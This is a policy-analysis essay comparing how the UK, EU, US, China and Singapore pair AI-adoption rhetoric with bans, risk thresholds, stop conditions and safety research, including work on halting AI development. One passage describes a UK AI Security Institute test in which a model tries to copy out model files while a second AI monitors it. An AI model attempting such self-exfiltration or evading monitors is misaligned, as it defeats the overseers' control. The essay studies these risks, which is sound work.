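Koundouri and colleagues also measured ten keywords, including "risk", "safe" and "ethic", as a share of all the words in each country's documents. "Risk" made up 0.742% of the British text and 0.046% of the Chinese text. These figures are a poor guide to how seriously a government takes danger. The EU's AI Act has one of the highest shares for "risk", at 0.885%, but "high-risk" is a legal category in that law, so the drafters had to repeat it constantly.

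The researchers guess that lawmakers either think existing laws can cope with AGI or intend to wait until somebody has built it. Waiting would fit equally well with a belief that AGI is inevitable, far away, or impossible. The researchers are also encouraged that academic papers on AI law are increasing faster than papers on AGI, but this is not very reassuring, because a paper on AI law may have nothing to do with AGI.

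### Risks that officials mention and put off

In *Strategically Constructed Narratives on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Guenduez and Mettler tried to measure the stories in the national AI policies of 33 countries before ChatGPT had much effect on policy. They used a structural topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how common each group is in different countries and years. They then read the policies to work out what story each group of words belonged to.

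A topic-modelling study of government AI documents found six common narratives, whose prominence varied between countries and over time. Governments mainly presented themselves as enablers, leaders or regulators of AI. None of these roles obviously fits a government that decides to do without AI, although a regulator can forbid particular uses. This is only weak evidence that no government considered doing without AI, because a topic model picks out common themes, and a few paragraphs on pausing or refusing AI would probably not form their own topic.

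Counts also show little about how a document handles the risks it mentions. In *(Re)framing Sustainability in National AI Strategies*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Maas (2026) examined how seven strategy documents from Austria, France and Ireland handle environmental harm. All three countries want to become stronger in AI and have signed up to the EU's climate goals. These aims conflict because AI data centres use a lot of electricity and water, and making their equipment requires mining.

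Maas identifies four ways in which drafters avoid the conflict. They leave out AI's environmental harms where they can, and describe AI as a tool for saving energy and adapting to climate change. When they do mention the harms, they usually cover only energy use and carbon emissions, and leave out mining, water use and discarded equipment. They also rely on future technology and policy to solve the problem, which lets them postpone dealing with it.

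A passage that postpones a problem in this way would probably score 2 on Hung and colleagues' scale, because it names a risk but sets out no measures. The American figures for environmental harm, with 38 mentions and only two detailed treatments, are what we would expect if drafters there also postponed the problem. But Hung and colleagues did not test this explanation, and short mentions can have many causes.

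Postponement is the closest of the four to an inevitability assumption. The drafters treat the growth of AI as settled and assume that a remedy will be found in time. A government could handle loss of control in the same way, by promising future safety research while going ahead with adoption. This does not show that any government has done so, and the thesis covers only three countries. All three belong to the EU, which has formally combined its digital and green goals in a "twin transition" policy. Their drafters therefore had an unusually strong reason to explain away the conflict between those goals.

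### Building a dataset that could test the claim

None of these studies scores inevitability language and risk coverage separately in the same documents. Hung et al. and Schwab et al. measured risk coverage but not the language, while Bareis and Katzenbach described the language without counting anything. A dataset with both scores would not be especially hard to build.

Researchers could start with the 95 or so published national strategies and their earlier editions. For each government, they would add the risk register, the main AI laws and any public security papers from the same years, in case those cover a risk the strategy leaves out.

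One team would score the language and another the coverage of risks, without seeing each other's results. The language team would look separately for each of the four claims that "inevitable" can express, from the forecast that someone will build powerful AI to the claim that this country must adopt it. It would also record passages that present AI as a choice, since many strategies describe AI as both inevitable and a choice. The team should score forewords separately, because ministers often use them to rouse readers.

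The coverage team would score government documents on their coverage of pause options, catastrophic risks and non-adoption, with privacy and cybersecurity included for comparison. The scale could have four points: no mention, a mention, an analysis, and a named office or budget. Schwab and colleagues' coding scheme already includes a category for moratoria, and their rules for recording an absence would keep researchers from confusing topics missing from a document with topics they hadn't checked for.

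Keeping the teams apart would avoid the main weakness of the African study only if each team also worked from suitable text. Before the language team started, an assistant could remove the chapters on risk and, as far as possible, the name of the country. Otherwise, a reader who knew that a strategy was British might expect it to be cautious.

Two people should score a good share of the documents independently and report how often they agreed, corrected for chance. A language model could score the rest once its scores match theirs on a test set, which would need extra examples of rare subjects. If documents elsewhere mention AI pursuing its own goals as rarely as those in the American collection do, a random sample of 100 would include only five or six that mention it, too few to tell a good model from a bad one.

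A study would also need enough documents to detect a difference. Suppose 75% of strategies with strong inevitability language neglected a subject, compared with 38% of the others, which is roughly the difference between the enthusiastic and instrumental African strategies. Researchers would need about 25 documents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the true figures were 50% and 30%, they would need about 90 in each group. That total of 180 is nearly twice the number of countries with a published strategy, so researchers would have to include the earlier editions.

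Those earlier editions would also allow the fairest comparisons, because a country's wealth and AI industry usually change less between two editions of its strategy than they differ between two countries. But many governments revised their strategies after ChatGPT's release, which may have made AI seem both more inevitable and more dangerous. Researchers would therefore have to compare countries that strengthened the language of inevitability with countries that toned it down in revisions made at about the same time.

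## Strategies with and without bans, thresholds or stop conditions

Until researchers build such a dataset, the best available test is to compare several governments' texts. If inevitability language makes governments less likely to restrain AI, those that use it most should have the weakest restraints.

Restraints vary in strength. A ban forbids a practice or product. A risk threshold is a level of danger or ability at which somebody has to act, though the action may be as mild as showing a model to an official. A stop condition specifies when work on a system, or its release, must stop. For each text, it helps to ask which sense of "inevitable" it uses, what restraint it includes, who can invoke that restraint, what triggers it, and whether anyone has used it.

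### Britain in 2021 and 2025

Britain comes closest to a controlled comparison, because its government published two national plans for AI a little over three years apart.

The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) begins with a ten-year plan "to make Britain a global AI superpower". In the foreword, two ministers warn that other countries "also race to deliver their own economic and technological transformations". The strategy lists three assumptions about the coming decade, including that AI will "become mainstream in much of the economy". It forecasts widespread use without claiming that nobody could stop AI, and it states that the choices people make now in developing AI "will shape the future of humanity".

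The same drafters took dangerous AI seriously. They named the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI and said it was critical to watch how the technology evolves and to steer it in a "peaceful, human-aligned direction". Two of the 39 key actions in their summary concern long-term safety. One was to set up a horizon-scanning team within six months to make government more aware of AI safety. The other was to work with defence, national security and leading researchers on catastrophic risks over the following year and beyond.

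None of the 39 actions bans a kind of AI or sets a risk threshold or a stop condition for models. The closest is a promise to use the National Security and Investment Act, which lets ministers block takeovers and other deals. In July 2022 they used it to stop the University of Manchester licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. Ministers can use this power to control who owns a technology, but not to stop anyone from developing it.

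Matt Clifford, a technology investor and outside adviser, wrote the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), and the government said it would take forward all 50 of his recommendations. Clifford admits that nobody can be certain what AI will look like in ten years. He argues that if progress slows, Britain will still gain from today's systems and from the computers and skills it has paid for, but if progress continues and Britain has no part in it, other countries will make the important decisions. He calls this an "asymmetric bet" that Britain "can and must make".

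Clifford compares investing with underinvesting, in a world where AI slows and in one where it keeps advancing. Investing looks like a good bet partly because he leaves out a world where AI keeps advancing and then causes a catastrophe, and the option of spending money to slow AI down. In such a world, a stake in frontier AI might help if it gave Britain a say over safety, which is one of his reasons for wanting a stake, but it might also do harm by adding another competitor to the race. He doesn't weigh these two effects against each other.

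His slogan is that Britain should be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". In its reply to the plan, the UK government (2025) similarly divided the world into countries that make AI breakthroughs and countries "left to buy" them, which leaves out any country that examines a breakthrough and turns it down.

The plan never mentions AGI or catastrophic risk. Yet Clifford recommends that the government "support and grow" the AI Safety Institute, which by then was testing frontier models before their release, and expand its grants for outside research. Safety research appears in two of his 50 recommendations, roughly the same share as in 2021. The government had stopped naming the danger in its main AI plan, but it now had a funded office working on it. Counting words in the two documents would therefore show attention falling, even though the number of staff working on the danger had risen.

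The plan contains no ban, threshold or stop condition either, and the boldest legal power Clifford suggests would loosen restrictions. If regulators proved too cautious, a central body could override a sector's rules by licensing trials of AI products. He would require an AI tool for public services to succeed in a pilot before the government spreads it, but most of the detail is about spreading successful tools faster. He says little about what a hospital or tax office should do if its pilot shows that it works better without the tool.

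Several other things changed between the two documents:

- Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024 and made economic growth its central aim.
- ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made very capable AI far more familiar to officials and voters.
- Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit and founded its safety institute in 2023, so later authors could leave the subject to specialists.
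- Officials wrote the 2021 strategy with a chapter on governance, whereas ministers asked Clifford for a plan about opportunities.
- Clifford was writing for a government with what he called a "tight fiscal situation".

Because so much changed at once, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of language. Race language was strong in both documents, so its presence alone cannot explain why only the first discusses catastrophe. Clifford probably did not leave catastrophe out of the second through ignorance or doubt, because he had represented the prime minister in preparing the 2023 safety summit. Most likely, he left it out because he was answering a question about growth.

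Ministers have since toned down the race language. In January 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said about data centres that "we shouldn't try to outrun the US or China", according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?* By then the government claimed to have met 76% of the plan's goals.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs from three parties on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. The gaps include the lack of a stop power, a legal right of access to models, controls on how companies train models and use them internally, and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. The MPs also write that Britain "must diffuse AI throughout our economy and society". They see no conflict, because they think people will not adopt AI that they don't trust. So the belief that a country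 must adopt AI can be a reason for a stop power as well as against one.

In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) reported in October that the UK government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

### What became of the Seoul thresholds

In May 2024, eight months before Clifford's plan appeared, 16 companies accepted a stop condition at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea. They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, and four more joined later. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each company promised to publish thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable unless the company reduced them. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

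No government could invoke this condition. Each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. The companies were due to publish their policies by the Paris summit in February 2025, but several missed the deadline. By the end of 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had counted 12 companies with a published policy. In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union had agreed to work on shared thresholds, but the main statement from the Paris summit contained none.

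Some companies then loosened their terms. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training whenever its safeguards fell behind, arguing that pausing alone would achieve little while competitors continued.

This is direct evidence that believing others will build AI anyway can weaken a restraint. It is not evidence that the belief stops research, because both companies kept testing their models for dangerous abilities, though they became less willing to promise what they would do about the risk.

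California lawmakers adopted part of the idea in a law signed in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, including how they set thresholds, and the European Union went further than this.

### The European Union's bans and its code

The European Commission promotes AI about as strongly as Britain does. Its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 aims to make Europe a leader in the technology, with very large computing centres called gigafactories. Its Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 encourages an "AI first policy", under which organisations should consider AI as a possible solution in every strategic decision, while weighing the risks. The main argument in both papers is that Europe must adopt AI to stay competitive.

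The strictest AI bans in this comparison are not in these two papers but in the EU's AI Act. The Act originally prohibited eight practices, and those bans have applied since February 2025. Among other things, it bans selling or using AI that scores people on their social behaviour and treats them unfairly as a result, or that builds face-recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet. It also bans software that infers people's emotions from all workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

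National authorities enforce the bans and can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Using a listed practice is itself a violation, so nobody has to prove harm in each case. Some bans have exceptions. For instance, police with authorisation may use live face recognition in public places to look for a missing person or prevent a terrorist attack.

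The EU AI Act's ninth prohibition took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and apps that make fake nude images of real people, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). European lawmakers added the ban within months of public anger early that year over sexualised images that people made with xAI's chatbot, Grok, which shows how quickly they can forbid a use of AI once its victims are visible.

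They did so in an amendment that mostly loosened the Act. It postponed the duties on high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Lawmakers thus tightened restrictions on a harm that had become a scandal while relaxing rules whose cost companies had complained about.

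None of the nine prohibitions is about loss of control or weapons. Those risks come under the safety and security chapter of the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers of the most advanced models who choose to sign it must look for four kinds of systemic risk: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, the developer defines tiers of risk in advance, usually by what a model can do, and decides which tiers are acceptable. The developer then tests the model and compares the results with those tiers, leaving a margin for error.

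Developers may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must reduce the risks, hold the model back or withdraw it. No other official text in this comparison has a stop condition that covers frontier model development. The condition is close to what the companies accepted in Seoul, and they still set their own limits.

The AI Act gives the code legal backing. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate models, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall one. A developer that refuses to sign the code, as Meta did, must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Outsiders will find it hard to tell how often the stop condition works, because a company that delays a risky model has little reason to announce the delay.

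### Race language and safety research in American policy

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has the most openly competitive language. Its introduction, which the Washington think tank CNAS reprinted with comments in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), describes "a race to achieve global dominance" and compares it to the space race. The plan acknowledges that the United States could lose, calling the opportunity "ours to seize, or to lose". It presents American victory as something to fight for, but takes the arrival of AI as given.

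The body of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), reproduced in the AGORA archive, does not treat adoption as inevitable. It says the bottleneck is now "limited and slow adoption", especially in large organisations, and blames distrust, confusion about the technology, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards. It calls for a "try-first" culture across American industry, which nobody would need to create if companies were going to adopt AI regardless. The plan treats reluctance as an obstacle to remove and does not ask whether a reluctant hospital, for example, might have good reasons.

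America's AI Action Plan recommends that once the Defense Department has successfully automated a workflow, it should "strive to permanently transition" that workflow to AI as quickly as practicable. An officer who later found that people did the job better would have to argue against standing policy.

The plan nevertheless includes a good deal of safety research. It acknowledges that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It proposes a programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on how models work inside, how to keep them under control and how to make them resist attack. It also calls for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, to test whether frontier models pose cyber risks or could help with weapons of mass destruction, and it calls for plans for responding when AI systems fail. To LawAI, a legal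 research institute, each of the plan's three actions on understanding models seemed useful for the security of frontier AI.

This combination counts heavily against the simple claim that race language crowds out work on dangerous AI, and it fits the narrower prediction better. The strategy justifies research on control on the grounds that the country could then use AI to its "fullest potential" in national security. It funds work that makes adoption easier but does not address what evidence would justify stopping.

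They could certainly have written a condition of that kind, because they wrote several others:

- Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers, with enforcement instead of voluntary promises.
- Federal agencies would buy large language models only from developers whose systems are free from "top-down ideological bias".
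- Companies could not send advanced chips to countries of concern, and officials would explore checking where the chips are.

So a model can fail a federal test for political bias, but the plan doesn't say how dangerous a model would have to be to fail a safety test. The chip controls are also a restraint on AI, but in other countries. They rest on the assumption that a government can slow AI development abroad, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody can stop it. The moratorium that Congress debated in 2025 would have halted state regulation of AI for ten years. After Congress dropped it, the administration sought a similar effect by threatening to withhold federal money from states with burdensome rules, as the CNAS researcher Vivek Chilukuri notes.

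The United States introduced a threshold on June 2, 2026, when the president signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners.

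Crossing this threshold does not stop anything. Developers choose whether to take part, and the order rules out using its provisions to create mandatory licensing or approval. The threshold covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was likely to escape human control but poor at hacking would not qualify. Because the benchmark is secret and participation is voluntary, outsiders cannot easily tell how often officials have used it.

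The order's history, unlike the strategies alone, offers a glimpse of a race argument affecting a decision. President Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May with technology executives present, but he cancelled because he disliked the text. PBS reported that he told journalists he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. The draft had given the government 90 days to review a model, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, whereas the final order gave it 30 days.

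In this case, a leader cited competition, and a safety measure was scaled back soon afterwards. But the measure survived, and the cut affected the time for reviewing models, not a research programme. Industry lobbying could also have produced this result.

The strongest American restraint of 2026 came from outside both documents. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the country had no safety law specific to AI, so the government used export-control law to suspend two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks in June. A government can therefore have the power to stop an AI model even if its AI strategy doesn't list that power as a safety measure.

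### China and Singapore

China's State Council set targets in its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 for new kinds of smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% of their potential use by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Like the American "try-first" culture, these targets suggest that officials think adoption needs encouragement.

China's restraints on AI are in texts other than its national strategy. Its rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, combine promotion and control. Chatham House, a British policy institute, quotes them as placing "equal emphasis on development and security". A company whose public chatbot could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. Officials can order the company to suspend the service if it breaks the rules. They use the registration system routinely and had registered 302 services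 by the end of 2024.

That makes China's gate the most heavily used in the comparison, but its main purpose is not to prevent catastrophe. Chatham House describes the Chinese approach as focused on regime stability, public safety and control over data and models. The 2023 rules forbid content that threatens state power, among other things. They also exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public, so a laboratory could build a dangerous model and use it internally without going through the gate.

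China's AI Safety Governance Framework gives more attention to catastrophe. A national standards committee revised it in September 2025, and the second version makes preventing loss of control one of its principles. It grades risks by where people use a system, how capable the system is and how widely it has spread, and it recommends ways for people to step in and shut a system off in an emergency. Companies have no legal duty to follow the framework. It doesn't recommend that developers halt work above a stated level of risk, so it is weaker on this point than the European code.

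Singapore's strategy is an example of what a government writes when no leading AI developer depends on its decisions. Denmark would be a poorer example because the EU's AI Act binds it whatever its own strategy says, although Clingendael's *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (2026) singles it out as an early mover with an extensive public strategy. *Strategising AI at the National Level*, from Singapore's training school for officials, the Civil Service College, notes that the country ranks first in an International Monetary Fund index of preparedness for AI.

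Singapore's second national AI strategy, published in December 2023, announces a shift "from opportunity to necessity". This is an unusually plain statement that a country must adopt AI. The strategy sets out 15 actions, including expanding the AI workforce to 15,000, but no stop condition.

Less than a year later, Singapore's parliament banned one use of AI, though the government considers the technology a necessity. From the time an election is formally called until voting closes, nobody may publish realistic fake images, video or audio of a candidate saying or doing something that never happened. The election's returning officer can order people and platforms to take the material down. The ban first applied in the general election of May 2025.

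### The texts side by side

| Text | Main claim about AI's arrival | Restraint on AI | Who can invoke it | Trigger | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK strategy, 2021 | AI will spread and Britain must keep up | Power to block deals, none on models | Ministers | Security risk from a buyer | Yes, for deals |
| UK action plan, 2025 | Britain must build and adopt AI | None | – | – | – |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Companies will keep building, within limits | Thresholds and a stop condition | Each company | Risk above the company's own limit | Some companies later loosened their terms |
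| EU strategies, 2025 | Europe must adopt AI to compete | None | – | – | – |
| EU AI Act's prohibited practices | None needed, since it regulates uses | Bans | National authorities | A listed practice | In force since February 2025, extended in December 2026 |
| EU code's safety chapter, 2025 | Companies will keep building, within limits | Thresholds and a stop condition | Developers, with the Commission able to order a withdrawal | Unacceptable systemic risk | Mostly hidden from outsiders |
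| US action plan, 2025 | America must win the race and adopt AI | Export controls on chips, none on models' danger | Federal agencies | A buyer in a country of concern | Yes, for chips |
| US order, June 2026 | America must lead and deploy AI quickly | Threshold for voluntary review | National Security Agency, if the developer takes part | Score on a secret cyber benchmark | Mostly hidden from outsiders |
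| China's "AI Plus" policy, 2025 | China must adopt AI, with targets | None | – | – | – |
| China's generative AI rules, 2023 | Development and security matter equally | Registration before launch, power to suspend | Internet regulator | A public service that could sway opinion | Yes, routinely |
| China's safety framework, 2025 | AI will advance and people must control it | Recommended emergency controls | Developers and operators | Loss of control or a serious failure | Advisory only |
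| Singapore's strategy, 2023 | AI has become a necessity | None | – | – | – |

All five governments say they must adopt AI, but none bases its case on AI being unstoppable, which is the only argument that would make it pointless to study a pause.

The governments make similar claims about adoption, so those claims cannot explain why their restraints on AI differ so much. The EU has nine prohibitions and a stop condition, while the United States has a voluntary review. Differences in legal tradition and in where AI developers are based are more promising explanations. The EU has long regulated products before they reach the market, and it has fewer leading AI companies to lose. The claims may still reduce restraint everywhere by a similar amount, which a comparison of governments that all make them could not detect.

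Almost all the restraints are in laws, rules and codes, which supports the view that strategies look one-sided because the restraints are set out in other documents. But this explanation is limited, because most of the restraints apply when someone sells, releases or uses a system. Only the Seoul commitments and the European code also apply during development, and in both the developer makes the first judgement. The texts contain many restraints on particular uses and some on dangerous models, but none provides for a halt across all companies or sets a threshold at which a government must seek one.

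The bans also show that governments can reject uses of AI without invoking catastrophe or ideology. They have mostly banned uses with obvious victims, such as monitoring employees' emotions or faking videos of candidates. None of these documents addresses the harder question of whether a school or court would work better without a permitted tool.

### How typical these governments are

Five governments could easily be unusual. Antoine and Chalmers scored 56 national strategies on eight themes in the LSE Business Review in 2026, which gives some idea of how typical these five are. They combined the scores into two measures: how far ethics and regulation outweigh growth and innovation, and how much the text is about delivering, for example, public services and data infrastructure. They then sorted the countries into four clusters by their scores on all eight themes.

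The growth-oriented cluster contains the United States, Britain, Australia, Brazil, Bangladesh and Ethiopia. Another cluster, which stresses the economy and public services, includes China, Singapore, India and Japan. The largest cluster gives more weight to ethics and regulation, and contains Canada, South Korea, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, France and Germany. A small fourth group, including Finland and the United Arab Emirates, gives little attention to any of the themes.

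Apart from EU members, the comparison includes no countries from the largest cluster, so it probably overstates how much the typical strategy covers growth and understates how much it covers regulation. Canada or South Korea would be the most useful country to add, since each has a domestic AI industry and a more cautious strategy.

Countries whose strategies emphasize regulation more do not necessarily have more restrictive laws. All four clusters contain EU members. France and Germany are in the largest, Denmark and Italy are with the United States, Estonia and Greece are with China, and Finland and Cyprus are in the small group. The AI Act's prohibitions bind all eight. Countries can therefore write very different strategies under identical bans, although the pattern doesn't show what each would have done alone, because their governments agreed on the bans jointly. Saudi Arabia's strategy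 is in the same cluster as Germany's, but no law like the AI Act applies in Saudi Arabia.

The scoring also does not measure how strongly any of the 56 governments believes that AI is inevitable, because that was not one of the eight themes.

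## What government research bodies study

A government that leaves catastrophic risk out of its strategy may still fund research on it, as Britain does through its AI Security Institute (AISI). Such bodies can do four kinds of work: measuring dangerous abilities, making systems safer, preparing for emergencies, and studying whether or how to halt AI development.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

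By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute had a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. *Our Research Agenda*, which the institute published in May 2025, lists six risk areas: cyber misuse, scientific abilities that people could misuse, other crime, autonomous systems, the resilience of society, and AI's influence on people. The institute favours risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, especially if the most advanced AI makes them worse.

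The autonomous systems team works on loss of control. It borrows methods from the nuclear and aviation industries, such as fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The team then breaks a dangerous ability into smaller ones and builds a test for each, often with fake websites and networks. It runs these tests on models before and after release. For example, it divided an AI system's ability to copy itself across the internet into 50 tasks. In one test, a model has to do a legitimate job while copying out the files that make up an AI model, without a second AI system noticing.

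The institute also pays for research on making systems safer. In March 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the Alignment Project, a group of funders that the institute supports, was distributing up to £27 million for research on keeping AI systems to the goals people set for them. A separate £5 million fund offers grants of up to £200,000. But in *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, the institute describes that gap as growing fast.

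Emergency planning came later. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre are working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

None of the six risk areas in the agenda covers how to halt AI development. The agenda describes three ways the institute can have an effect: informing governments, shaping international standards, and helping companies make their models safer. Advice on when to stop could count as informing governments. The institute doesn't publish some of its sensitive research aims, so it could have an undisclosed programme on halting, but halting is not among its public priorities.

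One possible reason is that the institute needs the companies' cooperation. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make them share models and relies on their goodwill. A team that must ask a company for early access to its next model has an obvious reason not to publish a plan for stopping that model. This is an inference, but it would explain the gap even if no one at the institute believed AI was inevitable.

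### The American, Korean, European and Chinese bodies

In June 2025, the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems. Loss of control is not on that list, but CAISI's tests of hacking ability are relevant to it because a system that escaped would probably need to hack.

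CAISI has also been less stable than its British counterpart. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to put CAISI into law and authorize its funding. A new administration can rename or redirect an office more easily if no law sets out its job. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall resigned in July after three months as director, and that the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology took over temporarily.

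South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 inside a state electronics research institute. The safety institute's remit covers AI's technical limits, misuse and loss of control, a wider range of risks than either the American centre's list or South Korea's own AI law covers.

The European Union's AI Office is a regulator, so it studies risks mainly to supervise companies. Its work includes loss of control because assessing that risk is part of the EU's code of practice for developers. Uuk and colleagues, who graded the evidence for loss of control, advise the office not to dismiss it, but also not to divert resources from risks with better evidence.

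China's closest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network launched in February 2025 by several research bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It represents China in discussions with foreign institutes. Its members do the technical work, so the association has no single research budget to compare with Britain's.

The table covers public remits and programmes only. Any of these governments may have secret work that it leaves out.

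| Body | Measuring dangerous abilities | Making systems safer | Preparing for emergencies | Studying whether or how to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes, including loss of control | Yes, with its own research and grants | Yes, for incidents with AI agents | Not in its six risk areas |
| US CAISI | Yes, mainly cyber, biological and chemical | Yes, through voluntary guidance | Some, through standards | Not in its remit |
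| Korea's AI Safety Institute | Yes, including loss of control | Yes | Little public detail | Not in its remit |
| EU AI Office | Yes, for four systemic risks | Mostly through duties on developers | Companies must report serious incidents | Not in its remit, though the Commission can have a model withdrawn |
| China's association | Yes, by its members | Yes, by its members | Mostly a job for other agencies | Not in its remit |

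### The Singapore Consensus

Scientists and officials from these bodies have also tried to agree on what everyone should study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out the results of a meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026. Its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and took part as individuals. They included staff of the British, Korean and Japanese institutes, the EU AI Office and a Chinese state research academy. The list of contributors includes nobody from CAISI or any other part of the US government.

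The document groups research under risk assessment, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems in use, and societal resilience. Societal resilience became a separate heading in 2026 because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

The risk assessment chapter has a section on loss of control. The contributors think current systems are not yet capable enough to cause it, and admit that assessing the risk still relies more on prediction than on measurement. They also cover a slow version, in which AI systems gradually gain influence over the economy, culture and government. This is one of the few places where an official research agenda comes close to addressing non-adoption, since people could lose control this way simply by handing over more and more decisions.

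Elsewhere the document mentions the estimated 6.8 billion people who don't use generative AI and treats them as an under-represented group that researchers should consider when they study AI's effects. This concern is sensible, but it differs from asking whether some of these people are better off without generative AI.

The contributors limited themselves to technical research and left policy research out. This divides the study of a halt in two. Several technical parts are in the agenda:

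- hardware that would let companies or states prove they are keeping a commitment without revealing trade secrets
- clear red lines for abilities that undermine human control
- ways to measure how far developers have automated AI research
- secure systems that would alert outside authorities when a developer's internal use of AI crosses a regulatory threshold

A verified pause would need most of these. But who could declare a pause, what a treaty would say and how development would resume are policy questions. The agenda's companion report on AI agents does include "interruptibility", but that means being able to stop a particular agent while it is working.

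The organisers almost certainly knew of the idea of a pause. Their steering committee included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who signed the 2023 open letter, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which published it. The document probably omits a pause because it focuses on research that rivals can share without giving up much, as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. Halting would require the leading companies and countries to give up a great deal.

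### What research on halting would involve

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has published the fullest list of questions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400, grouped under four possible futures. In one, governments build an "Off Switch", the technology, laws and institutions they would need to halt AI development on demand. A "Halt" is the decision to use the switch worldwide. A government could build the switch while hoping never to use it, and Barnett and Scher argue that it would also help against terrorism and other threats.

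Much of the work concerns verification. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, describes a scheme in which countries would install special-purpose hardware in data centres to record what happens there. They would also build a data centre that all sides had checked and trusted, where computers could analyse sensitive records without exposing them. One side could then learn whether the other had kept the rules without learning how its models work. The prospects are worse for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where the report predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules.

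*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses another approach, in which a small processor added to each AI chip could prove what the chip has done and limit what it will do. This would work only on chips with the extra processor, so researchers would also have to find out what people could do with the millions of older chips without it.

Governments would then have to monitor computing power. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which are easier to find than a few researchers with laptops. Barnett and Scher ask how much computing power frontier AI will need, which chips governments should monitor after a halt begins, and how to verify that a known data centre is following the rules.

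The question about future needs matters because a fixed limit weakens as methods improve. Suppose a treaty caps training at 100 units of computing power when the most dangerous models need 1,600. If better methods halve the requirement every year, after four years a developer could train such a model within the cap. Researchers would need to estimate how fast methods improve, and decide how often to lower the cap and whether to restrict research on better methods as well.

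Limits on training would also do little about dangerous models that already exist. Barnett and Scher therefore include research on protecting a model's files and the trade secrets behind it from theft, and ask what governments could control besides chips and security.

Triggers are the events or test results that would start a halt. The government institutes' tests could supply much of the evidence, but somebody has to decide which result is bad enough and who may act on it. These decisions are better made in advance, since people who have just spent billions on a model will be tempted to explain away a worrying test. Barnett and Scher ask what emergency plans governments and AI projects should have, and how an American national project to build advanced AI could recognise that its strategy had become too dangerous.

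Deciding when to end a halt is probably the hardest part. Barnett and Scher would keep a halt in place until the field had "justified confidence" that it could continue without catastrophe, which they think might take decades. A government would want to know what evidence could ever justify that confidence. It would also need to decide which research to allow during the halt, because safety researchers might need powerful models to study.

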